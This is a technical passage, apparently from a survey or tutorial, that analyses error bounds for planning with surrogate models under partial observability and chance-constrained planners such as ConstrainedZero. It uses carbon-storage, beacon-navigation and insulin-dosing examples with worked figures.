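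In the caprock example, the distance is 0.18 for a leaky reservoir and 0 for a sealed one, or 0.018 on average. With a leak penalty of 99, $G$ is 99 and the bound is 1.78. The actual difference in value for the policy "test, then inject if the test is quiet" is 0.89. The bound is twice the actual difference because it allows for rewards between −99 and 99, while the rewards in this example lie between −99 and 1. Adding a constant to every outcome would not change the difference between the models, so $G$ can be half the range from the worst outcome to the best. Here that is 50, which lowers the bound to 0.90.

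The policy has to choose actions based on observations rather than beliefs, because a rule about beliefs can lead to different actions in each model. Take the rule "inject if the leak probability is below 1%". After a quiet test, the leak probability is 0.12% under the surrogate, so the rule leads to injection, but it is 1.22% under the full model, so the rule does not. The theorem also assumes that the starting belief is correct, which is why Lev-Yehudi and colleagues use the full model for real observations. A planner that replans after every observation may not carry out the rest of the policy it evaluated, so the bound applies to each plan when it is made but not to the whole sequence of decisions.

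Bounding the loss from planning on the surrogate takes one more step. Let $B(\pi)$ be the right-hand side of the inequality, $\hat{\pi}$ the best policy in the surrogate and $\pi^*$ the best policy in the full model. The surrogate can undervalue $\pi^*$ by at most $B(\pi^*)$ and overvalue $\hat{\pi}$ by at most $B(\hat{\pi})$, so

$$V_Z(\pi^*) - V_Z(\hat{\pi}) \le B(\pi^*) + B(\hat{\pi})$$

To show that the plan is nearly optimal, we need a bound that covers every possible policy, because $\pi^*$ is unknown. It is easier to show that the plan is good enough, because its value in the full model is at least its value in the surrogate minus $B(\hat{\pi})$, and both terms depend only on the chosen plan.

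### Computing the bound without the full observation model

Before planning, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compute a table of distances for 2,048 states, using 256 observations for each estimate of $D$. This requires evaluating about 524,000 observations under both models, but a builder can do it overnight.

During planning, the program needs the average distance at the next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It obtains this by reweighting the table:

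$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(s') \mid s,a\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{T(s_n \mid s,a)}{Q(s_n)}\,D(s_n)$$

Here $s_n$ are the $N$ states in the table and $Q$ is the density from which the builder drew them. A state in the table receives a high weight if the action is likely to reach it. Dividing by $Q$ corrects for regions that the table covers more densely. The planner multiplies the result by the largest remaining reward and sums these products along each simulated run, as it does with rewards. Each action in the search tree then has an estimated value and an allowance for model error.

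Several shortcuts make this fast enough. The program drops table states where the distance is below 0.0001, which left 251 of the 2,048. For each simulated state, it uses only the table states within 0.6 of it, and it simulates only 30 of the 250 particles in a belief this way. Anyone reusing the published settings should check the 0.6 cut-off. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues describe it as four standard deviations of the robot's motion, which implies a standard deviation of 0.15, but they also list 0.15 as the variance. If 0.15 is the variance, the cut-off would discard 30% of the transition probability, and the allowance could be too small.

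The method needs a transition model with a known density, which a deterministic simulator does not have. It also needs a table that covers the state space. At the same spacing, increasing the state from two dimensions to six would require $2{,}048^3$ entries, about 8.6 billion. A builder could limit the table to the region the plans are likely to visit, but would then need another argument for states outside it.

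The planner also represents each belief by a limited number of particles, which adds error. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero with high probability as the number of particles grows, both for the value and for the allowance. However, the margin the proof guarantees is too wide to be useful at practical particle counts. In their test problem, total rewards lie between about −114 and 114. By their formula, limiting the particle error to 10 points with 95% probability would take about 1.5 billion particles per belief, but the experiment used 250. The proof also assumes a particle filter that never resamples, that is, never replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. But the program had to resample because the filter otherwise ran out of useful particles in some runs.

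The complete guarantee also requires a planner with its own error bound. POWSS is one such planner, but Lev-Yehudi and colleagues consider it too inefficient for practical use. They ran their experiment with PFT-DPW, a faster planner whose tree nodes are whole particle beliefs.

### The beacons experiment

In the test problem, a robot moves through a walled arena and has 15 steps to reach a gate two units wide. It is equally likely to start on the left or the right of the gate. Six beacons stand in a row near the top, and each lights a circle with a radius of one unit. The robot's position readings have a standard deviation of about 0.3 units in the light and 5 in the dark. The robot gains 100 points for reaching the gate and loses 50 for hitting a wall.

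The surrogate replaces a mixture of 1,126 Gaussians with a single one, and it differs from the full model only in the light. The estimated distances at lit states range from 0.07 to 0.12, with a mean of 0.083. Both models have the same shape around the robot's position at every lit state, so the true distance is the same at all of them and the spread must be sampling error. With 256 observations per state, the highest estimate was almost 50% above the mean. A builder who reads a single entry from such a table should allow for an error of this size.

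Lev-Yehudi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with each observation model, using 500 simulations per decision. The surrogate kept its large speed advantage even though the planner also had to compute the allowance. They then compared the highest-valued actions under the surrogate with those of a cautious policy, which picks the action with the highest value after subtracting the allowance. The two often differed during the first seven steps, when the robot was mostly near the light. At step 4 of one run, for example, the highest-valued action under the surrogate was to move left, while the cautious policy picked moving down towards the gate.

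The cautious policy tends to avoid the light because the models differ only there. Each step in the light adds between 8 and 10 points to the allowance, which is large compared with the reward of 100. But the robot can best determine its position in the light, so avoiding model error can mean acting on less information. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compared only the choice of actions and did not report whether the cautious policy reached the gate more often or hit fewer walls.

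### A bound on the failure probability

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues bound the value, but the same argument works for safety. Count 1 for a run that enters the unsafe set and 0 for a run that does not. The average of this count is the failure probability. Its range is 1, so the factor in the bound is one half:

$$F^{\pi}_{Z}(b) \le F^{\pi}_{\hat{Z}}(b) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{Z}}\left[D(s_t)\right]$$

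In the caprock example, the policy "test, then inject if the test is quiet" fails with probability 0.1% in the surrogate. Adding the allowance, which is half of 0.018, or 0.9%, gives 1.0%. This is exactly the failure probability in the full model.

The bound is exact here because every alarm that the surrogate wrongly predicts prevents a failure in the surrogate. It can be very loose for other plans. If the operator runs the test and then walks away whatever the result, the failure probability is zero in both models, but the allowance is still 0.9% because the formula counts every difference between the observations, whether or not it affects an action.

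The bound applies at the starting belief. Like the failure probability itself, it can be larger once the operator has seen a result. For example, the total of 1.0% becomes 1.22% after a quiet test. If a result has a probability of only 1%, the same allowance of 0.9% could mean failure in nine out of ten cases where that result occurs. A small allowance at the start therefore gives little guidance on what to do after a rare observation.

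Over many steps, the requirement becomes very strict. To keep the allowance at 1%, the average distance per step must be at most $0.02/H$:

| Number of observations | Largest average distance for an allowance of 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.0002 |

The beacons task has 15 steps, and the distance in the light is about 0.083, so a single step there adds more than 4% to the bound. To keep the bound within 1%, the robot could spend an average of only a quarter of a step in the light. In the earlier example of a slightly brighter camera image, the distance was 1.997, so one observation would add almost 100%.

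A builder can often reduce the allowance by comparing only the information that the policy uses. Suppose a policy passes each camera image through a detector and responds only to the verdict "obstacle" or "clear", so that the verdict is the observation. If the detector correctly reports an obstacle with probability 0.95 in the full model and 0.9505 in the surrogate, the distance is 0.001, even if the images themselves are easy to tell apart. Over 15 steps, the allowance is 0.75%. However, estimating the difference between the two probabilities with a standard error of 0.0002 requires about 2.4 million independent images from each model.

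The failure probability under the surrogate is also an estimate, and the selection effect can make the figure in the search tree too low. The builder should therefore run new simulations of the finished policy on the surrogate, which is fast enough for this, and add a margin for sampling error. The allowance for model error needs no correction for selection because it holds for every policy, provided the table of distances is accurate wherever the policy goes.

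### Errors in the transition model

The one-step-at-a-time argument also works for a surrogate transition model. If the transition and observation models are both surrogates, their distances add up. Replacing the separate averages with the largest distance $\varepsilon$ over all states and actions gives a cruder formula that is easier to use.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove this version for a hidden state, an endless horizon and a correct observation model. If the reward at each step lies between $-R$ and $R$, the loss from using the surrogate's best policy in the full model is at most

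$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

The reward at step $k$ comes after $k$ transitions, each of which adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the distance between the models. The expected reward at that step therefore differs between the models by at most $kR\varepsilon$, and the discounted sum of these differences is at most $\gamma R\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound includes a factor of 2 because this error can affect both the chosen policy and the best one.

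With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward limit of 1 and an error of 0.01, the loss can be as large as 7.6. Total rewards lie between −20 and 20, so this is 19% of the full range. If the error exceeds 0.053, the bound is larger than the whole range and gives no information. At a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to 0.0101. The bound is loose partly because the formula treats every early error as permanent, although in many systems the effect of an error fades.

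*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) derives the same formula for problems where the planner sees the state. A hidden state therefore does not make this bound worse, as long as the observation model is correct.

The largest error can give a misleading picture when the surrogate is accurate almost everywhere. If the error is 0.01 in most states but 0.5 in one region that good plans never enter, the formula gives a possible loss of 380 on a scale with a range of 40. Chow and colleagues avoid this by lowering the reward for each state and action in proportion to its own error $e(s,a)$:

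$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a)$$

With the same discount factor and reward limit, an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.19 points per step and an error of 0.5 lowers it by 9.5, so the planner avoids the badly modelled region. They prove that the value of any policy under these lower rewards is never above its true value. Their procedure plans with the lower rewards and accepts the new policy only if its value is higher than the known value of a baseline, such as a company's current strategy. Otherwise it keeps the baseline. The possible loss now depends on the errors in the states that the best policy visits, and the procedure never returns a policy that is worse than the baseline. But it may keep the baseline even when a better policy exists, because the deduction assumes that any error could lose the largest possible future reward.

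These bounds are useless for most deterministic surrogates, such as the neural flow models for carbon storage, because two deterministic predictions that differ at all have a total variation distance of 2, as the pressure example showed. For these models, the builder can treat the rock as a hidden state that never changes and the well readings as the observations. A slightly wrong flow prediction then only shifts the average of a noisy reading, and the distance is small if the shift is small compared with the noise. Even so, to keep the allowance for one reading at 1%, the surrogate must predict the reading to within about a fortieth of the sensor's standard deviation. The builder must also add the probability that the surrogate predicts no leak for a plan that leaks in the full simulator.

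### When a more accurate model still gives a bad plan

Kara and Yüksel show that plans do not always improve as the surrogate gets closer to the full model, if "closer" only means that the predicted states are nearly right. In their counterexample, the state is a number between −1 and 1, and it starts at 1. The decision maker has to guess the state at every step without useful observations, and the penalty is the squared error. In the full model, a state at exactly 1 or −1 moves to either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and any other state moves to 0. The surrogate is the same, except that it predicts 0.99 or −0.99 instead of 1 or −1.

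The surrogate's first prediction is off by only 0.01, but its next one is completely wrong, because 0.99 leads to 0 and the true value, 1, does not. The best guess after the first step is 0 in both models. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total cost of that policy is 19 in the true model and 0.93 in the surrogate. Moving the first prediction closer to 1, say to 0.9999, doesn't help, because the surrogate's estimated cost then approaches 0.95 rather than 19.

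The guesses are still correct in this example, so the surrogate causes no loss. It would cause a loss if the decision maker could leave at the start for a cost of 5. A planner using the surrogate would estimate the cost of staying at less than 1, so it would stay and incur a cost of 19. Real systems can have similar jumps. A reservoir dome that is 99% full still holds its gas, but once it is full, any gas the operator adds spills out.

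Kara and Yüksel also prove that the loss does shrink to zero under stronger conditions. The main ones are:

- The true distribution of the next state changes gradually with the state and the action.
- The surrogate's predictions approach the true ones even if the state and the action shift slightly at the same time.
- A small change in the state causes only a small change, in total variation, in the distribution of observations.
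- The cost is bounded and changes gradually, and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded.

The counterexample violates the first condition, because the true dynamics jump at 1 and −1. A noiseless sensor violates the third, because its readings at two neighbouring states do not overlap. The drill holes in the mining problem are noiseless sensors, since they reveal the exact ore concentration. When a condition is violated, this theorem gives no assurance, but planning may still work. Even when the conditions hold, only the bound based on total variation, and not this theorem, gives how accurate a surrogate has to be for a given loss.

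Kara and Yüksel list total variation convergence among the kinds that are not sufficient in general, but they also prove that the loss vanishes under it when extra conditions hold. The conditions matter because surrogates can become accurate for each action separately without becoming accurate for all actions together. Suppose an operator can place a well anywhere along a one-kilometre line, and every location leaks in the full simulator. Surrogate number $n$ is correct except at locations strictly between 0 and $1/n$ kilometres from the start of the line, where it predicts no leak. At any fixed location, all surrogates from some point on are correct. But every surrogate still wrongly predicts that some locations are safe, and a planner that searches for safe locations will pick one of them. The extra conditions rule this out by requiring the error to vanish even when the chosen action changes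 from one surrogate to the next. A bound on the largest error over all states and actions also rules it out, but a test at a fixed set of well locations would not.

These theorems assume that the observation model is known. Kara and Yüksel outline how to handle errors in both models, one at a time. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, by Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), cites work by Demirci and others with computable bounds for policies based on approximate transition and observation models.

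### How much observation error a finished policy can tolerate

All the results so far start from a measured error and bound its effect. Kraske and colleagues instead start from a finished policy and an acceptable loss of value, and compute the largest error in the observation model that keeps the loss within that limit. A builder can then compare this maximum with the surrogate's measured error.

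The model error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the surrogate and the full model in the probability of any single observation. With only two possible observations, the total variation distance is twice as large. In the caprock example, if the true chance of missing a leak is $\delta$ higher than in the surrogate, the surrogate's policy fails with probability $0.1 \times (0.01 + \delta)$. To keep this probability within a 1% limit, $\delta$ can be at most 0.09, which is exactly the full model's distance from the surrogate.

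For longer problems, Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller. This is a policy with a fixed number of memory states, each of which specifies an action and the next memory state for every observation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a value of $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
2. Combine the states of the problem with the memory states of the policy, and let every observation probability vary by up to $\delta$.
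3. Compute the lowest value that the policy can have under any such probabilities.
4. If the loss is acceptable, try a larger $\delta$, and otherwise a smaller one. Halve the search range each time.

The search works because a larger $\delta$ allows more observation models, so the lowest value cannot rise. In step 3, the algorithm handles the change of state and the observation separately. If it merged them, the worst case could include combinations of probabilities that no real observation model would produce.

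Kraske and colleagues tested three standard problems. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. In Baby, it decides when to feed a baby that it can only hear. In RockSample, a rover checks from a distance which rocks are worth collecting. The table shows the tolerance for two levels of acceptable loss:

| Problem | Tolerance for a 5% loss | Tolerance for a 25% loss |
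|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 |
| RockSample (5 by 5 grid, 3 rocks) | 0.1413 | 0.7063 |

No single accuracy target for observation models could suit all three problems. For a 5% loss, an error of 0.09, as in the caprock surrogate, would be acceptable in RockSample but is 29 times the tolerance in Tiger. Even completely wrong observation probabilities reduce the value in RockSample by only 35%.

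The tolerance also depends on the policy. In a quality-control example, one policy uses a machine that classifies parts correctly 99% of the time, and another uses a machine that does so about 90% of the time. Both accept about one in 100 faulty parts, so the second policy must combine several measurements. It tolerates considerably more measurement error than the first, unless the acceptable share of faulty parts is around one half or higher. A builder whose surrogate is not accurate enough could therefore look for a policy that depends less on any one observation, instead of improving the surrogate.

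Kraske and colleagues solve two versions of the problem. In the first, the observation model's error stays the same throughout, as it usually does with a surrogate. In the second, the error may also depend on the history. The second version allows more errors, so its tolerance is never higher than the first's and is safe to use in both cases. In a small rover problem with an acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerance was 0.1078 for the first version and 0.1006 for the second. The second version is also much easier to compute. Its algorithm solved a RockSample problem with 16,385 states in about half an hour. The algorithm for the first version took about three and a half hours on one with 6,273 states, and ran out of memory on some small Tiger problems.

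This analysis is much more precise than a general bound because it follows the effect of each error through the actual policy. But it only works with finitely many states and observations, and the builder has to write down all their probabilities. It also assumes that any observation with zero probability in the model is impossible in reality. If a surrogate gives zero probability to a sensor reading that the full simulator can produce, the computed tolerance does not apply.

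## Planning under a limit on the probability of failure

The bounds in the previous section apply to a policy that a planner has already found. Under a chance constraint, the planner must find a policy that keeps the probability of failure within a limit, so it estimates each action's risk of failure as well as its reward during the search. In large problems, a surrogate often provides the risk estimate too.

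### Limiting an average cost or a failure probability

Many constrained planners limit the expected total cost instead. The designer gives each undesirable event a cost, and the planner maximises reward while keeping the average discounted sum of costs within a budget. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes an example in which an agent with noisy observations crosses a grid containing unsafe cells. With a budget of about 0.692, a near-optimal policy earns a reward of 3.426 at an average cost of 0.684. Without the budget, the reward rises to 3.898 and the cost to 1.302.

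Different failure rates can produce the same average cost. An average of 0.684 could come from a cost of 1 in 68% of runs or a cost of 10 in 7% of them. The average equals the failure probability only if every failed run costs exactly 1, every other run costs 0, and the planner does not discount. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, a leak in year 50 counts as a cost of only 0.077, so a limit of 0.01 on the average cost would allow a 13% chance of such a leak.

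A chance constraint treats small and large leaks alike. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) instead limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counting from the worst. Suppose two injection plans each have a 1% chance of leaking, but a leak would release 0.1 megatonnes under one plan and 10 under the other. Their average losses over the worst 5% of outcomes are 0.02 and 2 megatonnes. The published search works with visible states, so a planner with a hidden state would have to adapt it to beliefs.

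To enforce a cost budget, planners often subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. They tune $\lambda$ automatically, raising it when the estimated cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that these methods guarantee staying within budget only once the search has converged, so a planner that stops early may exceed it.

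They also criticise planners that apply the limit only at the start of each plan. In the caprock example, a planner with a 1% limit pays for the test because the whole policy just meets the limit at the start. When it plans again after a quiet result, the risk of injecting is above the limit, so it does not inject. The money spent on the test is wasted because the first plan did not account for the limit being applied again.

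### Learning the failure probability

ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, adds a chance constraint to a method modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each node of its search tree is a whole belief, so every simulated step requires a belief update. As mentioned earlier, a neural network saves it from playing each simulation out to the end. The network has three outputs, or heads:

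- The value head estimates the future return. It trains on the returns of complete simulated runs.
- The policy head suggests which actions to try first. It learns to imitate the choices that the search ends up making.
- The failure head estimates the probability that the run will fail from this belief onwards. It trains on a label of 1 for runs that later fail and 0 for the rest.

Training alternates between running the planner with the current network and retraining the network on the results. The failure head therefore learns how often the planner's recent policies fail in the planner's own simulator. If that simulator is an optimistic surrogate, the head learns a failure rate that is too low. The head also has few failures to train on once the planner behaves well, because 1,000 runs of a policy that meets a 1% limit contain only about ten.

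The network receives only the mean and spread of the belief. In one of the test problems, an agent must stop within one unit of the origin. If it is equally likely to be at −0.9 or 0.9, stopping is certain to succeed. If its belief is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, stopping fails 27% of the time, but the network receives the same input and so gives the same risk estimate. The search corrects this error when it simulates the stop itself, because it computes the immediate risk from the full belief.

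### Adding up risk along a branch

Let $p$ be the probability that an action fails immediately and $p'$ the estimated probability of a later failure. ConstrainedZero combines them as

$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

and passes the result up the tree. An immediate risk of 1% and a later risk of 2% give 2.98%. The program can also multiply the second term by a factor $\delta$ to give later failures less weight. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the estimate lower than the failure probability in the constraint, by an amount that grows with the delay.

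Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent. This assumption is false when failure depends on a fixed geological unknown. Suppose the caprock operator injects for ten years after a quiet test and learns nothing more about the rock. Failure means injecting into a leaky reservoir, so either all ten years fail or none do, and the true probability of failure is 1.22%. Treating the years as independent gives 11.5%, so a planner with a 5% limit would reject the plan even though it meets the limit.

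The formula can also underestimate the probability of failure, but only slightly. If the two failures can never happen together, the true probability is $p + p'$, and the formula is too low by $pp'$, which is 0.01 percentage points when both risks are 1%. When the assumption is wrong, it therefore tends to make the planner too cautious.

The formula is exact, even without assuming independence, if $p'$ is the later risk given that no failure has happened yet. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner uses this fact by removing failed simulated states before it continues down a branch. In the caprock example, this leaves only sealed reservoirs after the first year of injection, so the later risk is zero and the total is 1.22%.

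At each node, ConstrainedZero averages the combined risk over all simulations that pass through it. This average, $F(b,a)$, includes simulations that tried poor actions deeper in the tree, so it can differ from the risk of the plan that the search finally selects.

### A threshold that moves during the search

At belief $b$, the search picks the action that maximises

$$\bar{Q}(b,a) + c\,P(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(b,a) \le \max\{\Delta_0, \Delta(b)\}$$

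Here $\bar{Q}$ is the estimated value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term is an exploration bonus like POMCP's, weighted by the policy head's preference $P$. $\Delta_0$ is the designer's limit on the failure probability, and $\Delta(b)$ is a separate threshold for each belief. It starts at $\Delta_0$ and changes after every new risk estimate, with a step size $\eta$:

- If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$.
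- If not, it falls by $\eta\Delta_0$.

The program then clips $\Delta(b)$ to the range between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the actions tried at that belief. The search uses the larger of $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta(b)$, so adaptation can only relax the limit.

The update comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for predictions that reality keeps checking. In one of their tests, a program predicts a range for a stock's volatility every day and aims to miss on 10% of days. After a miss it makes the next range wider, and after a hit it makes it slightly narrower. With a target miss rate $\alpha$, a starting setting $\alpha_1$ and a step size $\gamma$, they prove that after $T$ predictions

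$$\left|\text{share of misses} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}$$

The proof adds up the updates to show that the total change in the setting equals $\gamma$ times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses. The setting can't drift far, because beyond one end of its range the program never misses and beyond the other it always does, which reverses the drift. The gap therefore stays bounded, so the gap divided by $T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction gives, because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

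In ConstrainedZero, a "miss" means that an estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Both numbers come from the search, not from real outcomes. The rule therefore steers how often estimated risk exceeds the threshold during the search, not how likely the system is to fail. If the planner used the optimistic caprock surrogate, it would estimate a risk of 0.12% after a quiet test, record no miss and inject at a true risk of 1.22%.

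The theorem is about how often estimates exceed the threshold, although Moss and colleagues write that the threshold itself converges to the desired target. With a limit of 1%, the rule balances when 1% of the estimates exceed the threshold, so the threshold moves towards their 99th percentile. For a fixed stream of estimates spread evenly between 0 and 50%, it would settle at 49.5% with a limit of 1% and at 47.5% with a limit of 5%, so the stricter limit leads to the looser threshold. The real search is harder to predict because the threshold also affects which actions produce more estimates. But when Moss and colleagues tried larger values of $\eta$, the threshold did loosen faster, and the planner took more risk for higher returns.

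The final results use $\eta = 0.00001$, a step 500 times smaller than the one Gibbs and Candès used. With this step, a thousand estimates in a row above the threshold raise it by only one percentage point, and their bound gives no information until a single belief has been updated about 100,000 times. Clipping probably has a much larger effect than the gradual updates.

Clipping always leaves the search at least one action, because the threshold can't fall below the lowest estimated risk. The planner therefore keeps running even when every action is too dangerous. If an operator must choose between two wells with leak probabilities of 30% and 40%, clipping raises a 1% threshold to 30%, and the planner drills the first well. The program should compare the chosen action's estimated risk with $\Delta_0$ and raise an alarm when the risk is higher. Including an action that is always safe, such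 as ending the project, also helps.

Clipping can delay the exclusion of risky actions even when a safe action exists. Suppose the first estimates at a belief range from 5% to 8%, which raises the threshold to 5%. More simulations then lower one action's estimated risk to 0.5% and another's to 4%, while the rest stay above 5%. The threshold falls by only 0.00001 percentage points per update, so the search would need about 100,000 updates to exclude the 4% action. Adding a new action resets the threshold, but with only three actions in the problem, the search soon has no new ones to add.

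### Results on three tasks

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems:

- In LightDark, the agent moves up or down a line and must stop near the origin. It can measure its position well only near a light ten units away. Failure means stopping in the wrong place.
- In the collision-avoidance task, an aircraft can change its vertical speed to avoid an intruder. The first alert costs one point, and so does each reversal of direction. Failure means passing within 50 metres of the intruder's altitude when the two aircraft meet.
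- The carbon storage task uses the spillpoint model described earlier, and any leak is a failure.

In LightDark and collision avoidance, failure can happen at only one moment in each run, so the assumption of independence does no harm there. The table gives the failure rate over 100 runs and the average return for the full planner and for versions with parts removed:

| Version | LightDark (limit 0.01) | Collision avoidance (limit 0.01) | Carbon storage (limit 0.05) |
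|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| No adaptation | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Policy head alone | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
| Value head alone | 0.72; 28.00 | 0.16; −0.20 | 0.38; 4.27 |
| Failure head alone | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

The full planner's measured failure rates are at or below the limits, although 100 runs are too few to confirm a limit of 1%. Versions with higher returns in LightDark and carbon storage are not better planners, because these tasks subtract nothing for a failure. In LightDark, a correct stop earns 100 points, discounted for delay. Successful runs averaged about 81 points without adaptation and 13 with the full planner. Evidently, the version without adaptation stopped early and guessed, while the full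 planner took the time to find its position first.

The planner fails far more often without the rule, even though the rule can only relax the limit. Moss and colleagues attribute this to a fixed constraint taking no account of the outcomes of the planner's actions. The published action rule suggests a more specific cause. The program multiplies an action's score by zero if its estimated risk exceeds the threshold. If all actions exceed it, all scores are zero, and the choice depends on neither reward nor risk. This is likely to happen early in training, when the failure head is still untrained and may give every action a risk near 50%. The resulting runs fail often, so the failure head learns to predict high risk everywhere, and the scores stay at zero. With clipping, the search can always choose the least risky action, which gives the network better runs to learn from. Moss and colleagues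 did not test clipping without the gradual updates, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

The differences between 66 failures and one, and between 69 and five, are too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for collision avoidance is much weaker, since two equally safe planners could easily have three failures and none in 100 runs each.

Used alone, the failure head picks the action with the lowest predicted risk one step ahead. In carbon storage, it caused no leaks but earned nothing, and in collision avoidance it produced more alerts and reversals than any other version. In LightDark, it failed in 80% of runs, which shows that a head that works well inside the full planner can be dangerous by itself. Moss and colleagues don't explain this failure rate. Moving has no immediate risk in LightDark, so minimising risk alone gives little reason to stop, and the few successful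 runs earned about 0.25 points each, which means they came very late. The head may have reached situations that the training runs never covered, where a wrong prediction made stopping look safe.

The policy head without search came close to the full planner on every task. Most of the safe behaviour therefore came from training rather than from the constraint the planner enforces at run time. Search clearly improved return only in collision avoidance.

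All these tests used the same simulator for planning and evaluation, so they measure how well the planner handles errors in its network, not a wrong transition or observation model. Moss and colleagues caution that adapting the limit while planning with approximations can lead to deviations from the target, despite the conformal guarantee, and that leaving out adaptation doesn't guarantee the desired safety either.

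When the simulator is a surrogate, the builder can give the planner a stricter limit: the real limit minus the allowance for model error from the previous section. In the caprock example, that would lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%. The finished policy still needs the separate check with new simulations, because the network's estimate has no guarantee.

### Gating actions without a belief

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* drops both the belief and the tree search. The controller keeps a window of recent observations and actions, and a learned predictor gives each possible action a near-term risk $\hat{\rho}$ between 0 and 1. Several networks, five by default, estimate the action's value. The controller combines the highest estimate $Q^+$ and the lowest $Q^-$:

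$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\hat{\rho})\,Q^+ + \hat{\rho}\,Q^-$$

A risky action therefore gets a more pessimistic value. The controller also excludes actions whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If that excludes every action, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. ConstrainedZero does something similar when clipping sets its threshold.

The main test used a diabetes simulator with ten virtual patients in each age group. The controller chose an insulin dose every three minutes, based on the last 24 minutes of readings and doses. The table shows results for adults over 14 days, where the target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL:

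| Controller | Time in range | Time too low | Time too high | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 144 s |
| Classical feedback (PID) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 81 s |
| Safe-PPO (learned policy) | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 77 s |
| Belief-based planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 1,351 s |

Risk gating kept patients' glucose in range longest and needed about a tenth of the belief-based planner's computing time. But results varied by 12 to 19 percentage points between patients, so risk gating's 1.6-point lead over classical feedback means little. Safe-PPO was better at avoiding low glucose, which is the more immediate danger. The risk-gated controller also had extra rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so its safety can't be credited to the gate alone.

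Compared with a learned policy without constraints, risk gating reduced the average safety cost from 110 to 37 on one simulated navigation task, and roughly halved the reward. On another, it reduced the cost from 278 to 106. Both costs are still above 25, the limit researchers commonly use with this benchmark.

The risk predictor's output had a correlation of 0.998 with its target, but the target was the same risk formula applied to the glucose level that followed, not an independent record of harm. The predicted risk exceeded the threshold of 0.25 in almost half of the steps, so it is better to read it as a hazard score than as a probability of failure.

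*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating* also proves that, with high probability, the chosen action's true risk is at most slightly above the threshold. The proof assumes that the predictor is accurate for every history and action and that some action meets the threshold. The guarantee covers the risk of each step, not of the whole run. With a 1% risk per step, the chance of at least one failure over 100 independent steps is 63%. The theory also assumes that old observations quickly lose their importance. That may be reasonable for insulin, but the caprock test matters for as long as the operator injects, and its result would drop out of a short window of recent observations. The paper does not claim that a window and a risk score can replace a belief in general, or that they are enough for optimal control.

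### Planners with proven constraint satisfaction

Zhitnikov and Indelman give a guarantee that holds whenever the search stops. Their planner requires every belief in the search tree to have at least a given probability of being safe, such as 99%:

1. The search picks an action and moves all the simulated states forward. It checks what share of them is safe before drawing any observation.
2. It draws an observation, updates the belief and checks the share again.
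3. If either share is too low, it deletes the action and removes its contribution from all the averages further up the tree.
4. Otherwise, it discards the unsafe states, replaces them with copies of safe ones and continues down the branch.

The check before the observation helps when the search has drawn only a few observations. The safety probability at that point is the average over all possible observations. If it is below 99%, at least one observation leads to a belief below 99%, even if the search hasn't drawn it. Even when the average passes, an observation outside the tree can lead to an unsafe belief. Removing deleted actions from the averages also improves the value estimates, because the planner will never take those actions.

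This limit is stricter than a chance constraint in one way and looser in another. With a 99% requirement, the planner removes injection as an option after a quiet caprock test, even though a 1% chance constraint applied at the start would allow injection then. But over 15 steps, a risk of up to 1% at each step can add up to a total risk of 14%.

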